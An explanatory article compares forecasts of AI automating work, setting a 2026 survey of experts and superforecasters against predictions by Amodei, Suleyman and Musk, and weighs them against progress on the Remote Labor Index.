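In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, those better than nine-tenths of their colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median answer was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

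Both dates assume that AI reaches this point before 2100. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of that and gives 2050 as the middle date if it happens. The forecaster then sees a 40% chance (half of 80%) that AI reaches this point by 2050, so their middle date without the assumption would be later.

Leaders of AI companies have predicted less extreme changes much sooner. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months.

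| Forecast | Date | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | February to August 2027 | AI fully automates most computer tasks |
| Musk, September 2026 | End of 2027 | AI handles nearly all digital tasks |
| Amodei | By May 2030 | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear |
| Musk, November 2025 | Late 2035 to late 2045 | People can live well without a wage |
| Superforecasters | 2047, if this century | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
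| Experts | 2050, if this century | The same |

Suleyman's forecast is about the tasks AI can do, while Amodei's is about what employers will do. An insurer might have software that can handle every claim and still keep its staff for years because of regulators or its own caution. Neither man predicted that people would be able to live without a wage. If Amodei is right, between 17 and 34 million Americans could be looking for work by 2030 with no universal high income to support them.

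Musk's forecast requires more than the panel's, because it also needs capable robots and either low prices or payments to everyone. Yet even the latest date in his range is two years before the superforecasters' median. Anyone who agrees with him has to think the superforecasters are many years too cautious, because the robots and the income would have to come at the same time or later.

The panel may well be too cautious. It answered before Fable 5 came out, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. The company leaders could also see their own unreleased models. But unlike the superforecasters, they raise money and sell products on the expectation of rapid progress.

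The index gives some support to the shorter dates. In October 2025 the best agent failed on 39 projects for each one it completed, and by November 2026 the ratio was about 1.4 failures to one success. If the odds improved by the same factor over the next year, AI would complete about 95% of the projects near the end of 2027, when Musk expects it to handle nearly all digital tasks. This projection uses only two data points, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. Even a 95% completion rate would apply only to self-contained work with a written brief. The panel's question also covers jobs such as managing a nursing home, which involves calming angry families and persuading tired nurses to stay for another shift.
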